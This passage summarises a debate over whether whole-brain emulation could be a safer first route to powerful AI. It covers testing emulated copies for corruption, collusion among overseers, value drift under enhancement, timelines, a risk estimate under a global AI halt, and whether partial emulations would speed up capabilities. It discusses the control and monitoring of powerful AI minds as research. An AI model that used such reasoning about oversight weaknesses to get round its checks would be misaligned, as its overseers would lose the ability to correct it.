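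Many powerful people have behaved badly, but none of them first went through the tests that engineers could run on copies of an emulation. Eth hopes that a group of emulations from diverse cultures would combine the best of human values. Diversity would also make it less likely that several overseers abuse their position at once. Suppose that each of three overseers has a 10% chance of doing so, and that it takes at least two to cause serious harm. With three unrelated people, the risk of serious harm is 2.8%. With three copies of one person facing the same temptation, it could be close to 10%, because whatever corrupts one copy will probably corrupt the others.

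Benson-Tilsen also worries about an uploaded person who is very powerful and cut off from humanity. He still thinks the risk would be well worth taking, because he expects superhuman engineered AI to kill everyone. Someone who thinks engineered AI carries a small risk would have less reason to accept the risk from uploading.

Controlling an emulated person also raises a moral problem. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) says that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. If an emulated person has experiences like ours, it is hard to justify resetting them whenever they refuse an order, or putting a hundred copies through a staged temptation. Greater resemblance to a human strengthens both the case for trusting the copy and the case against treating it as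 a tool.

### Making an emulation smarter

A more ambitious plan is to start with an emulated person and gradually raise their intelligence above the human level. Djbinder thinks this would be harder to do safely than improving an engineered system. If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, a change large enough to make them much smarter could also alter their values. The brain also has no design documents, whereas developers chose the AI's architecture and can rebuild it.

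That comparison favours engineered AI somewhat too much. The post says people can see far more of a language model's internal states than of a human's. This is true of living humans, but engineers could also record every variable in an emulation. Interpreting the records is difficult for both language models and emulations.

Eth replies that emulated people would not want to become someone they disapprove of, so they would choose their modifications carefully. But each modification slightly changes the person who judges the next one. Engineers could keep the unmodified original running and ask it to evaluate its successor. The original should notice crude changes in character, but it may not be able to follow the reasoning of a much smarter mind.

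Eth also counts the difficulty of improving a brain as an advantage, because it makes a sudden runaway increase in intelligence less likely. If he is right, an emulation could be relatively safe but a poor starting point for superintelligence.

### Which would come first

Emulation can be the first powerful AI only if it arrives before engineered AI. In an optimistic estimate, Max Schons, co-author of the 2025 survey with Zanichelli, expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. This assumes that researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, and his margin of error for the human emulation is 20 to 50 years. Djbinder expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

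Human-level AI could speed up emulation research, but chemistry and biology would still take time. The post estimates the remaining stages as follows:

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Measuring how neurons change, on cells that need one to three months to mature | 3 to 12 |
| Scanning and testing at least one mouse brain | 2 to 4 |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 |

Each stage depends largely on the one before, so together they would take 7 to 20 months. Engineered AI would keep improving in the meantime. These figures are one person's estimates for an industry that does not exist, so they could be far off. But nobody in the debate offers a detailed schedule on which emulation beats engineered AI. The LessWrong comment *I think you’re overly confident that WBE would be irrelevant* calls such a win very unlikely, even with targeted funding. It attributes much of the brain's size and complexity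 to things an AI program could leave out.

One reply is that governments might agree to halt AI development worldwide, which would give emulation time to catch up. Djbinder considers this the best case for funding the research now and estimates what $100 million would achieve:

1. The money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days.
2. Those days matter only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before emulation was ready. If the halt has a constant chance h of ending each month and an emulation takes T months to build, arriving Δ months earlier helps with a probability of about h · Δ · e^(−hT). With T = 12, the best possible value is 0.9%. The post uses 0.3%, since the timing is unlikely to be ideal.
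3. There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful for safety at all and, if they are, a 10% chance that politics allows a halt.
4. If everything works out, having emulations in time lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 gives a reduction in risk of three in a million. Every input is a guess, and raising both chances in the third step to 50% would make the result 25 times larger. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing where people disagree than for estimating the risk reduction. Someone who expects a long halt, or who trusts emulated people more than djbinder does, will get a much higher value from the same formula.

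### Whether emulation research does harm

Benson-Tilsen goes further and argues that the research would probably make things worse. He thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, so his objection concerns what researchers would produce along the way:

1. A brain has many kinds of parts and processes, and some are much harder to copy than others. Researchers will therefore have partial emulations long before they have a complete one.
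2. If a complete emulation would be powerful, some of the partial ones will be too.
3. AI developers don't need the result to be human. They could take an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it for whatever they want.
4. The safety benefit arrives only with an accurate copy of a whole person.

Benson-Tilsen argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would therefore be bad, and that a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Secrecy is unlikely to help, because the work is too large and difficult for one isolated group. He says he is far from an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

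The first step is well supported, since every simulation so far has been partial. The third has much less evidence. Benson-Tilsen has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and he attributes this to how little neuroscientists can copy yet. The fly controller by Jin and colleagues is a small example of what he fears, because they trained a network with an animal's wiring to do a job, though it ran slower than an ordinary network.

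Another commenter objected that AI companies are improving their systems rapidly without help from neuroscience, so leaks would hardly matter. The commenter added that developers can already record every activation in a language model and still have no theory of its intelligence, so a brain scan may not reveal one either. Benson-Tilsen replied that the case for emulation assumes a brain can do something important that current AI cannot. If so, researchers will have put at least part of that ability into a computer before they finish the emulation. His argument also doesn't require anyone to understand a partial emulation, since developers can train a system they do not understand.

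Benson-Tilsen also thinks emulation research would undermine the halt on AI development that djbinder's best case depends on, because it could lead to new learning algorithms during that halt. Djbinder is less worried and estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. Both claims could be true, because djbinder's figure is an average that includes projects that achieve little, while Benson-Tilsen is worried about the ones that make serious progress.

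Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at complete human emulation would probably do harm, but he defends connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Biologists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he expects a full map of it to teach AI developers little more. A map also captures a brain at one moment. It may help show what an animal knows, but language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, and it would be more dangerous to learn how a brain works out something new. But he thinks a map would help a great deal with understanding the Steering Subsystem, which biologists know less well.

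Benson-Tilsen is not convinced that anyone can reliably tell safe projects from dangerous ones. He thinks AI safety researchers have often accepted a little progress in AI capabilities in exchange for a lot of progress in safety, with bad results. Byrnes answers that past failures are a reason to examine each argument closely, not to reject them all. Benson-Tilsen mostly wants to delay powerful AI, while Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it indefinitely and wants to have a solution ready.

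Benson-Tilsen says he might support a race to emulate a human if a company had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project could then reveal little new, and trying to finish it quickly might be worthwhile.
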